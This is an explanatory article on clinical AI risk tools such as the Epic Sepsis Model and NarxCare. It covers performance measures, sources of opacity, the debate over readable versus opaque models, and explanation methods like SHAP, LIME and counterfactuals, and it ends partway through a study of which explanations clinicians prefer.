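# What clinicians need to understand about AI risk tools, and how people can oversee them

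## Clinical risk tools and what it means to understand one

A clinical risk tool is software that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a bad outcome, as a probability or a category, or to give advice based on that estimate. It is a type of clinical decision support, which includes any program that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Doctors have long estimated risk on paper by adding up points for age, blood pressure and similar signs. Many newer tools run inside the electronic health record, recalculate automatically throughout the day, and use more data than a person could add up. Many are also opaque, meaning the nurse, doctor or pharmacist who acts on the result cannot follow how the software reached it.

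Most American hospitals now use such tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey, weighting answers from 2,203 hospitals to represent the country. It found that 69% used predictive AI, which the survey defines to include older statistical scores as well as machine learning. When asked about particular uses, 70% reported predicting risks or the course of illness for inpatients, 59% identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up, and 41% recommending treatments. Three-quarters of the hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplies their health record system.

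These figures count hospitals rather than decisions, and they rely on one informed respondent at each hospital. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, mostly for summaries and paperwork, and only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between hospitals' and doctors' answers proves little, but some doctors may not think of a score running in the background as AI that they use.

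### Three tools

Sepsis is organ failure brought on by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the leading US supplier of health-record software, gives every adult in the emergency department or on a ward a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By Epic's own count, 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Tools that predict general deterioration work in much the same way. The model used in the experiments in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) takes 55 vital signs, laboratory results and demographic items and estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive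 care within 24 hours.

NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, shows prescribers a patient's overdose score when they look the patient up while deciding whether to prescribe, rather than setting off an alarm. It draws on the state databases that record prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and 52 of the 54 US monitoring programmes have adopted it, according to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*. The score runs from 0 to 999. *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use* describes inputs including doses, overlapping prescriptions, and how many clinicians and pharmacies the patient has used.

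A dosing tool goes further and proposes the action itself. For example, a program for an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys might use the patient's weight, kidney function and last measured drug level to estimate how fast the body clears the drug, and then display a dose. The calculation accounts for the risks of giving too much or too little, but the screen shows only the dose in milligrams and the interval in hours. Unlike a doctor reading a sepsis score of 31, who still has to work out what to do, a doctor using this program only has to accept the proposed dose.

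### From the record to the bedside

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department at noon with a fever and a cough, in a hospital that runs the second Epic model. A nurse enters his temperature, pulse and blood pressure and sends blood to the laboratory. Staff first affect the result here, because the software can use only what somebody has measured and recorded. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who do not yet have a complete blood count. Wong and colleagues found that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan began within that hour and without a count, so the model could not reliably warn of them. Staff who know this can draw blood sooner and will not be reassured by the absence of an alert.

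The model then combines 66 features of the record into a score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that the score is not a probability, so a score of 31 does not mean a 31% chance of sepsis. Nobody at the bedside can change how the features are combined, but the hospital can use Epic's software to refit the model to its own past patients before switching it on.

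Say the man scores 18 at half past twelve and 31 an hour later. A score sets off an alert only if it reaches a threshold, which each health system sets for itself. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four health systems, and it ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those thresholds, our patient would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

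The hospital also decides who receives the alert and whether to silence repeat alerts for the same patient for a while. The evidence on silencing conflicts. Wong and colleagues recommend it because an eight-hour pause substantially reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause and found that the model then distinguished patients who would develop sepsis from the rest hardly better than chance. Their likely explanation is that an early false alarm silences a later correct one. Their study is a preprint from a single network of three hospitals, which ran the model without refitting it to local patients, so it does not settle the question. It is still reason enough for a hospital to test its silencing rule along with the model.

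A clinician becomes involved only at this point. She examines the man, and may know things that nobody has typed into the record. She can order cultures and antibiotics, keep watching him, or dismiss the alert. She can also treat him for sepsis when no alert has appeared. If she acts on an alert, she may treat him earlier than she otherwise would have. At the four systems, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order that suggested a clinician already suspected sepsis. But she is involved only in the last two steps. Other people chose the data, the threshold and the silencing rule, often months earlier.

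### How to measure whether a tool is any good

An invented example shows what the usual measures mean. Of 1,000 ward patients, 50 will deteriorate, and a tool sorts them as follows.

| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how often alerts are right. This is the positive predictive value, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. It is low because patients who stay well outnumber those who deteriorate nineteen to one, so even a 10% error rate among them produces many false alerts. On a ward where only 20 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same sensitivity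 and specificity would give 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 14%.

Lowering the alert threshold catches more deteriorating patients but adds false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC doesn't show the workload at the threshold the hospital uses, *Transforming sepsis management* also recommends reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at realistic alert thresholds.

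Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of 100 patients given a risk of 10%, about 10 should deteriorate. A tool can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a fault doubled every predicted risk, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who calls intensive care at a predicted risk of 20% would be calling for patients whose true risk is 10%. Calibration can also look good across a whole hospital but be poor within particular groups of patients.

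The second Epic model had a high AUROC but a low positive predictive value. Across 227,091 hospital encounters, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. At the thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, so 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four systems, but sepsis was rarer there, at 1.8% of the encounters analysed, and only 20% of flagged patients had it. In Oregon the model ranked patients less well, but 6.4% of encounters involved sepsis and 26% of flagged patients had it.

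A risk tool's measured performance also depends on what an evaluator counts. Tuttle and colleagues analyzed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly results depend on the time windows the researchers chose, but they are closer to what a clinician experiences, because alerts arrive one at a time and nobody on the ward knows in advance which score will be the patient's highest.

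### Two sources of opacity

A tool can be opaque because it is complex or because its owner keeps it secret, and the two Epic models show why the distinction matters. The first was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A clinician with the list of weights could in principle check a score by hand, but Epic did not publish the model, so it was opaque despite being simple. The second, also proprietary, is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before it. Publishing this model would not be enough to make it transparent, because a doctor with every tree in front of her still could not trace a score through them while a patient waits.

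Disclosing how a risk tool works removes secrecy but does not make the tool less complex. With NarxCare, secrecy alone is already an obstacle. *Automated opioid risk scores* describes it as a black box because the company does not publish information about its data sources. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tested models they had reconstructed from NarxCare's technical specifications.

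The Epic case does not show whether simple models are better or worse than complex ones. The first model did badly in several outside tests, and the second beat it at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. But besides changing the type of model, Epic addressed earlier criticisms of the method and let hospitals refit the model locally, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from complexity.

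### Three kinds of understanding

"Understanding" a risk tool can mean knowing how it works in general, why it gave a particular output, or how far to rely on it for a particular patient. The literature has no settled terms for these meanings. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" for how a model works overall and "explainability" for the reasons behind a single prediction. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) uses "interpretability" for the reasons behind a single prediction and "understandability" for how the system works. A vendor who promises an "interpretable" model may therefore mean that clinicians can understand how it works overall or why it made a particular prediction.

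General knowledge of a model covers its inputs, how it combines them and which patients it was trained on. This knowledge can expose a flaw that no single output would reveal. For example, the first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model was partly picking up their suspicion. Wong and colleagues list this as one possible reason for the model's poor results.

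Knowing why a particular score is high is a separate kind of understanding. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the amount of oxygen a patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission contributed most to his predicted risk. A nurse who sees that can check whether the entry is correct, and whether he was given that much oxygen because he was deteriorating or because a colleague was being cautious.

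Neither kind of knowledge shows whether scores like this one have turned out to be right. To judge that, a clinician needs to know the tool's calibration, preferably in her own hospital, and how uncertain the present estimate is. Bakumenko and colleagues distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. Some cases are ambiguous however much training data the model has, and more testing of the patient may help. In others, the model was trained on too few similar patients, and it may be best for the software to give no estimate. Clinicians do not always make these distinctions. In interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues, on which *Before the Clinic* relies, one intensive-care clinician asked for the equation and its weights, while clinicians also regarded a certainty score as a sort of explanation.

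### Where the disagreement lies

Disagreements about opaque tools in medicine are mostly about which of these kinds of understanding someone must have before acting, and who must have it. Some people would allow only readable models, whose whole calculation a person can inspect, for high-stakes decisions. Others accept opaque models as long as a separate method explains each output. A third group cares more about testing than explanation, and would trust a tool that has performed well on patients like those it will be used for. Still others doubt that a busy clinician can oversee the software alone, whatever the screen shows, and want the hospital to choose it, monitor it and withdraw it if necessary. Much of the dispute is about facts: whether readable models are less accurate, whether added explanations describe the model faithfully, whether results from one hospital hold at another, and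 whether clinicians notice when an output is wrong.

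## The view that only readable models should be used

Some researchers would keep opaque models out of high-stakes medical decisions, at least where a readable model (called "inherently interpretable" in the literature) performs as well. The best-known case for this view is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin objected to the common practice of building a model that nobody can follow and then a second model to explain it.

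### The argument against added explanations

The second model is usually simpler than the first and imitates its outputs. Rudin argues that if it imitated them perfectly, people could use the simple model and discard the opaque one. So if the opaque model is still needed, the explanation must differ from it for some patients. If the two agree for 90% of patients, the clinician gets a wrong explanation for one patient in ten and cannot know which, so she has reason to doubt every explanation and the model behind it.

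An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely and still misdescribe the calculation. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, although the first model never used race. Similarly, if a hospital's deterioration model relies on oxygen flow, an explanation might attribute its prediction to the patient's bed being in a high-dependency bay, because patients on high-flow oxygen tend to be there. A nurse who checked that explanation would check the bed's location instead of the oxygen flow. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". She makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which show which parts of an image a model used but not how it used them.

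Rudin also argues that readable models make it easier to combine a score with information outside the record. A doctor using a point score can see that it does not include a patient's fall at home last night, and can raise her own estimate of the risk. With an opaque score, she cannot tell whether other entries already reflect the fall, so she may count it twice or not at all. Rudin points to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

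In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) apply the argument to medicine. They want developers to treat readability as a design requirement from the start, because an accurate opaque model may depend on a spurious correlation that nobody notices until it causes errors. They think an accountable model also needs external validation (tests on patients from other places or periods), good calibration, a stated uncertainty and checks for bias.

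### How readable models work

With a point score, a clinician adds up whole-number points for a few findings and looks up the total in a table. Doctors have written hundreds of these by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the items and the points. Rudin shows a score that an algorithm produced, which uses five items to predict re-arrest within three years. Totals range from −1 (a risk of 11.9%) to 4 (a risk of 95.3%).

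A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the user tries in order, stopping at the first one that fits. One of Rudin's examples has only three rules. It predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no re-arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The algorithm that wrote it looks for the list with the lowest value of

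share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem in general, although the algorithm solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Additive models allow more detail. They have the form

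logit(p) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … 

where p is the patient's risk, logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and b0, the intercept, is the starting value. Each function f takes a single input, such as age, and returns the amount that this input adds or subtracts. In ordinary logistic regression every f is a straight line. In a more general additive model it can be any curve, for example one that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. A reader can print each curve and look at it separately. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which developers can draw as heat maps.

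An invented model for the risk of dying from pneumonia has an intercept of −2.5. For one patient, age adds 0.9, asthma subtracts 0.6, and other findings add nothing. The sum is −2.2, and 1/(1 + e^2.2) gives a risk of about 10%. Without the asthma term, the sum is −1.6 and the risk is about 17%. A hospital that admits patients above 15% would therefore send him home only because of the asthma term. A doctor who read through the terms would probably question that minus sign, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

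### The pneumonia case

This example is based on a real one. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one of the rules it learned was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

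Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Using a model based on this pattern to decide on admission would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. It could have fixed this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they contained. It chose logistic regression instead, which was less accurate but let a person change the weight on asthma by hand.

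In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, which described 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. About 11% of the patients had died. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of inputs, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The researchers say an expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

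Reading the other terms revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently treated that range as normal and entered a zero, which was the value for 91% of patients.

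The asthma term is wrong only for some purposes. Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use, since an insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how that patient would fare if sent home. There is a strong practical argument for being able to read a model before using it, because testing it on more records of the same kind would not expose this problem. Those records would contain the same asthma pattern, and deleting the term would probably make the model look slightly worse.

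Deleting the term does not fully repair the model, however, because it treats asthma as irrelevant. The researchers believe that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. It is hard to learn how much higher from the records, because most of the asthmatic patients in them went to intensive care. An expert therefore has to supply the number. If the expert in the invented example had chosen +0.6, the patient's risk would be 27%. Caruana and colleagues also measured accuracy only on past records and did not test whether repairing a model improved care.

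### Readable models built from clinical notes

Point scores and additive models need numbers or categories as inputs, but much of what clinicians know about a patient is in free text. A concept bottleneck model handles this in two stages. The first turns the text into named concepts, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, and the second calculates the risk from those concepts alone. If the first stage gets a concept wrong, a clinician can correct it and see how the risk changes.

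*Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HACHI that uses this structure. An AI agent built on a large language model reads past notes, picks out phrases associated with the outcome, and proposes yes-or-no questions. It answers each question for every patient, fits a simple weighted sum, and keeps new questions that improve predictions. Clinicians and data scientists then review the result and change the agent's instructions or the data for the next round. The questions are called "hard" concepts because each answer is a plain yes or no. Some other concept models use "soft" concepts, which are strings of numbers labelled with a concept's name that nobody can read directly.

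The aim of one test was to predict traumatic brain injury in children who came to two California emergency departments after a head injury, so that fewer would need a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation. The team started with 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who did not, and asked for a five-question model. The first model reached an AUROC of 0.92, but a clinician could see that two of its questions were suspect. One asked whether the note mentioned a coma scale, which reflects how staff write notes. The other asked about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually know about only after a scan. Many of the children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis, and some notes contained scan results despite a filter meant to exclude them. The team removed these patients, which cut the brain-injury group from 400 to 304, and the same model's AUROC fell to 0.88.

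After the third round, the questions looked medically sensible and the AUROC was 0.90. The team checked the two hospitals separately and found an AUROC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. In the fourth round, the team gave the hospitals equal weight, and the AUROC rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland. The final questions concern loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and normal gait.

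Feng and colleagues compared this model with PECARN, the rule emergency doctors most often use for this purpose, and with a model built from a list of risk factors that OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, produced in a single attempt.

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACHI, final round | 0.91 | 91% | 81% |
| Risk factors from OpenEvidence | 0.85 | 91% | 64% |
| PECARN | 0.75 | 94% | 56% |

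The second test, on kidney injury after general surgery, was less impressive. The AUROC rose from 0.60 in the first round to 0.73 in the third, after the team noticed that the agent had considered the patients but not their operations. On patients from a later period, the AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for an established score. But at a sensitivity of 92%, the specificity was only 31%, so the model would flag about 69% of the patients who would not develop kidney injury.

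These results show that a short list of questions can compete with established scores, but they don't show how the models would work on a ward. In both studies the team chose equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so the results can't show how often an alert would be right in practice. The reviewers also saw results on held-out patients between rounds, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the model to those patients. In the preprint, Feng and colleagues note that all the work took place at one academic centre, and that a different team might not have arrived at similar questions. The language model that answers the questions is opaque, but the hospital doesn't need it at the bedside because a clinician can answer all five questions herself.

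### Whether readability costs accuracy

Even if Rudin is right about explanations, patients might be better off with an opaque model if it were much more accurate. She therefore also argues that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth, particularly for tables of meaningful measurements such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. She adds that being able to read a model helps developers find faults in the data, and fixing them can raise accuracy more than changing the algorithm would.

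Caruana and colleagues tested several methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUROCs.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
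| LogitBoost, a boosting method (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models matched or beat the opaque ones. Logistic regression, the simplest method, trailed by about 0.03 on readmission, and in the 1990s it had trailed the neural networks by far more on the other pneumonia dataset. So how much performance a developer gives up depends on which readable model they pick.

Recent work on tabular records points the same way, though none of it is decisive. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a readable program of medical rules and revise it in small steps after seeing its errors. They report that the program was about as accurate as the best existing methods, with the clearest advantages when there were few patients or the outcome was rare. As with the additive-model results, the people who ran the comparison had developed one of the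 methods. According to the University of Oxford's *Healthcare AI has a trust problem*, simpler models often outperformed complex ones on 2.8 million patient records. However, the simpler models included gradient boosting, the technique behind the second, opaque Epic sepsis model, so this finding supports readability less than it appears to.

The case is weaker for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, brought major gains there, and claims only that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. In one form, the model compares parts of a new image with typical examples and bases its prediction on the resemblance. A radiologist can look at the examples but cannot inspect the whole calculation, because a neural network still computes the similarity. Bektaş and Gönen, who support readable models, concede that simple scores may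 lack accuracy on complex data.

Free text lies somewhere in between. Feng and colleagues report that more complex, nonlinear models did no better than their weighted sums in either study. But they mainly compared their weighted sums with existing scores and lists of risk factors, not with a large opaque model trained directly on the notes, and they acknowledge that such models can predict well.

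Rudin proposes two rules that would make developers produce this evidence. The stricter rule would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The milder rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She thinks some rule is necessary because companies can charge for a secret model but would struggle to charge for a three-line model that anyone can copy. For tabular records, the milder rule seems reasonable on present evidence, since it would take a developer some analysis and would let a hospital see how much accuracy it gains from an opaque model.

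### Where readability falls short

People can read a model and still miss its errors. The 1990s team chose a readable logistic regression and knew about the asthma pattern, yet similar patterns for chest pain and lung disease went unnoticed for two decades. In the head-injury study, the clinicians caught the question about bleeding in the brain by reading the model. They could not have found the weakness at Mission Bay that way, because the five questions in the third round all made medical sense. Only testing each hospital separately showed that the questions worked poorly there.

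A readable model can also be too long to review in full. Rudin cites an estimate that a person can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The additive model for readmission had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that contributed most for each of three patients, and say that usually fewer than a hundred matter for any one patient. Those terms are still part of the model's actual calculation, whereas an explanation added to a model is not guaranteed to match how it calculates. But nobody is likely to review all 4,456 terms before the hospital starts using the model, so a harmful term that affects only a few patients could easily remain in it.

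Readers may also mistake a weight for a causal effect. In HACHI's kidney model, minimally invasive (keyhole) surgery has a weight of −0.74, which roughly halves the predicted odds of kidney injury. Surgeons may choose keyhole operations for patients who were already healthier, so the weight does not show that switching to keyhole surgery would protect a particular patient's kidneys. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own model, and leave it to human experts to work out the causes.

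Even the sign of a weight can mislead. In the second round of the head-injury study, a normal score on the coma scale raised the predicted risk, which the clinicians found implausible. One possible reason is that the model already counted loss of consciousness and altered mental status, so the weight reflected only what the coma score added to them. The team responded by accepting only questions whose weights had the sign the language model predicted on medical grounds. Clinicians will find the resulting score easier to accept, but the same filter would have hidden the asthma pattern, and with it the warning that the records reflected how doctors had treated patients with asthma.

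## The view that explanations make opaque models acceptable

Many developers and clinicians would rather keep an accurate opaque model and attach an explanation to each output than give the model up. One reason is that complex models sometimes predict better. Readable models predicted about as well in the comparisons above, but new methods keep arriving. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) cites a study in which TabPFN v2, a neural network trained in advance to handle many kinds of table, outperformed all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 samples. That result does not show how much a particular hospital would gain, but it makes a general ban on opaque models harder to defend.

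Clinicians also ask for reasons. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui et al., 2026) describes AICare, a tool that predicts preterm birth and, in dialysis patients, death. In early interviews, clinicians rejected a bare risk score because it didn't show how the disease had progressed. AICare therefore shows the patient's risk at each visit, a ranked list of the results that contributed most, and a short written summary.

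When a risk tool shows the reasons for its score, a doctor can compare them with what she knows about the patient. If the score is high mainly because the patient's albumin (a blood protein) is low, and she knows that a large infusion has just diluted his blood, she can discount the score. She can also tell the patient which results worry her, rather than only that a computer rated him as high risk.

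Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with 16 clinicians and trainees, who each assessed five cases with the tool and five without it. Participants reported less mental effort and more confidence with the tool, but their accuracy was about the same. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the model. Participants saw no risk score when working without the tool, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the score. It is also unclear whether more confidence is a benefit when accuracy has not improved.

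### Dividing a risk among its causes in the model

The most common explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) calculates these shares using Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings according to what each player adds.

Suppose a deterioration model has a baseline risk of 10%. Entering only this patient's lactate, a blood marker that often rises when tissues are short of oxygen, raises the risk to 20%. Entering only his age raises it to 14%, and entering both raises it to 40%. How much each input adds depends on which is entered first, so the method averages over both orders.

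| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 20 points (20% to 40%) |
| Age first | 26 points (14% to 40%) | 4 points (10% to 14%) |
| Average | 18 points | 12 points |

Lactate receives 18 points and age 12, which sum to the 30-point rise. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

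The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the prediction from the inputs in S alone, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The 55 inputs in the deterioration model that Brown and colleagues explained to clinicians can form about 36 quadrillion sets, so software has to take shortcuts or estimate the values from a sample.

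The averages also obscure the interaction between inputs. Lactate alone adds 10 points and age alone adds 4. The other 16 points appear only when the two occur together, and the method gives each input half of them. A doctor could not tell from a bar chart showing 18 and 12 that more than half of the rise comes from the combination.

Lactate's 18 points describe how the model calculated the patient's risk. Like the weights in a readable model, they are not causal effects, and they do not show what to treat. The lactate may be high because the patient is bleeding or has sepsis, which need different treatments. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that an input with a large SHAP value may simply stand in for something nobody measured.

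An attribution can therefore describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong about patients. If one of the 1990s pneumonia networks had learned the asthma pattern, a correct SHAP chart would have shown it, so supporters of added explanations can fairly say that the chart would have exposed the problem. Developers can plot the SHAP values of all patients in one chart and look for such patterns, although Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that small groups of patients can be hidden among the rest.

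### Why attributions can change when the prediction does not

Most models need a value for every input, so the software cannot enter lactate alone. It enters the patient's own lactate and takes the age from one or more reference patients. The choice of reference changes the explanation. Suppose the software compares the patient above with someone of the same age who has normal lactate. The baseline is now 14%, and the patient's lactate raises the risk to 40%. The explanation attributes all 26 percentage points to lactate and none to age, though the model and its prediction have not changed.

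Both answers are valid. The first explains why this patient's risk is higher than a typical patient's, and the second explains why it is higher than that of other people his age. Brown and colleagues built their baseline from the median values of 100 randomly chosen patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that an "average" patient may not resemble any typical clinical case. A clinician cannot interpret an attribution properly unless the screen shows the baseline.

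Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If the software fills in blood pressure readings separately, it may pair a systolic pressure of 80 with a mean pressure of 95, which is impossible because the mean cannot exceed the systolic peak. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's predictions for them may be meaningless, but the software still includes those predictions in the average. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the software may also divide that information's importance between them, so each input looks less important than the information itself.

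Another method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to those predictions, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, a second run can give the same patient a different explanation. A straight-line approximation may also fit poorly where the opaque model's predicted risk changes abruptly.

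Padmanabhan and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to the same opaque model's prediction for one patient in a public heart disease dataset. SHAP gave the type of chest pain the largest risk-lowering contribution, −0.15. LIME gave it only −0.02, and gave −0.13 to the absence of chest pain during exercise. The numbers are not on quite the same scale, because LIME's weights need not sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Still, a doctor would ask about the chest pain after seeing only the SHAP chart, but probably about the exercise test after seeing only the LIME chart.

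Checking whether explanations reproduce the model's output does not show which explanation is better. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), a study of COVID-19 admissions, found that SHAP agreed with the opaque model in all 50 cases. SHAP values sum to the model's prediction by design, so this agreement is little evidence that they divide the risk in a useful way. Because the sums are exact, Rudin's objection that an imitation will sometimes give the wrong output does not apply to SHAP, but her objection that an imitation can misdescribe the model's calculation still does.

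### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

A saliency map applies attribution to images such as X-rays. In the simplest version, software calculates how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the model's output. It then colours the pixels by the size of that effect and lays the colours over the image. Other versions use the later layers of a neural network, which respond to larger patterns, and produce a smoother patch of colour.

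These maps can expose some serious faults. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. A map that highlighted a label in the corner of the film would show a radiologist that something was wrong. A highlighted patch over the right lung is harder to interpret. The model might be responding to a collapsed lung or to the tube a doctor has already inserted to treat it, which can lie in the same place.

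A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to differ for a model's output to change. Brown and colleagues used a method that compares a high-risk patient with a sample of 100 others. It looks for the fewest measurements to replace with another patient's to bring the predicted risk out of the top 5%. For one patient, the changes were a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen.

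Nobody should read a counterfactual as treatment advice. For example, patients who need less oxygen are usually less ill, so a smaller number in the oxygen field lowers the score. A nurse who turned down a patient's oxygen might therefore lower the score while making the patient worse. A patient can also have many counterfactuals, and the one on the screen depends on the threshold and on which other patients the software searched.

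A rule-based explanation instead lists conditions that are enough to keep the output as it is. For the same kind of prediction, one rule in the study combined raised lactate, any supplementary oxygen, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. As long as all four held, changing other measurements was unlikely to take the patient out of the high-risk group.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

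Brown and colleagues compared these types of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. Each participant saw five realistic but synthetic patients whom the model had placed at high risk. Participants ranked the five measurements they thought most important, then saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule in random order and could revise the ranking after each one. They also rated, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), their agreement that each explanation increased their trust in the prediction and their understanding of the model.

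| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

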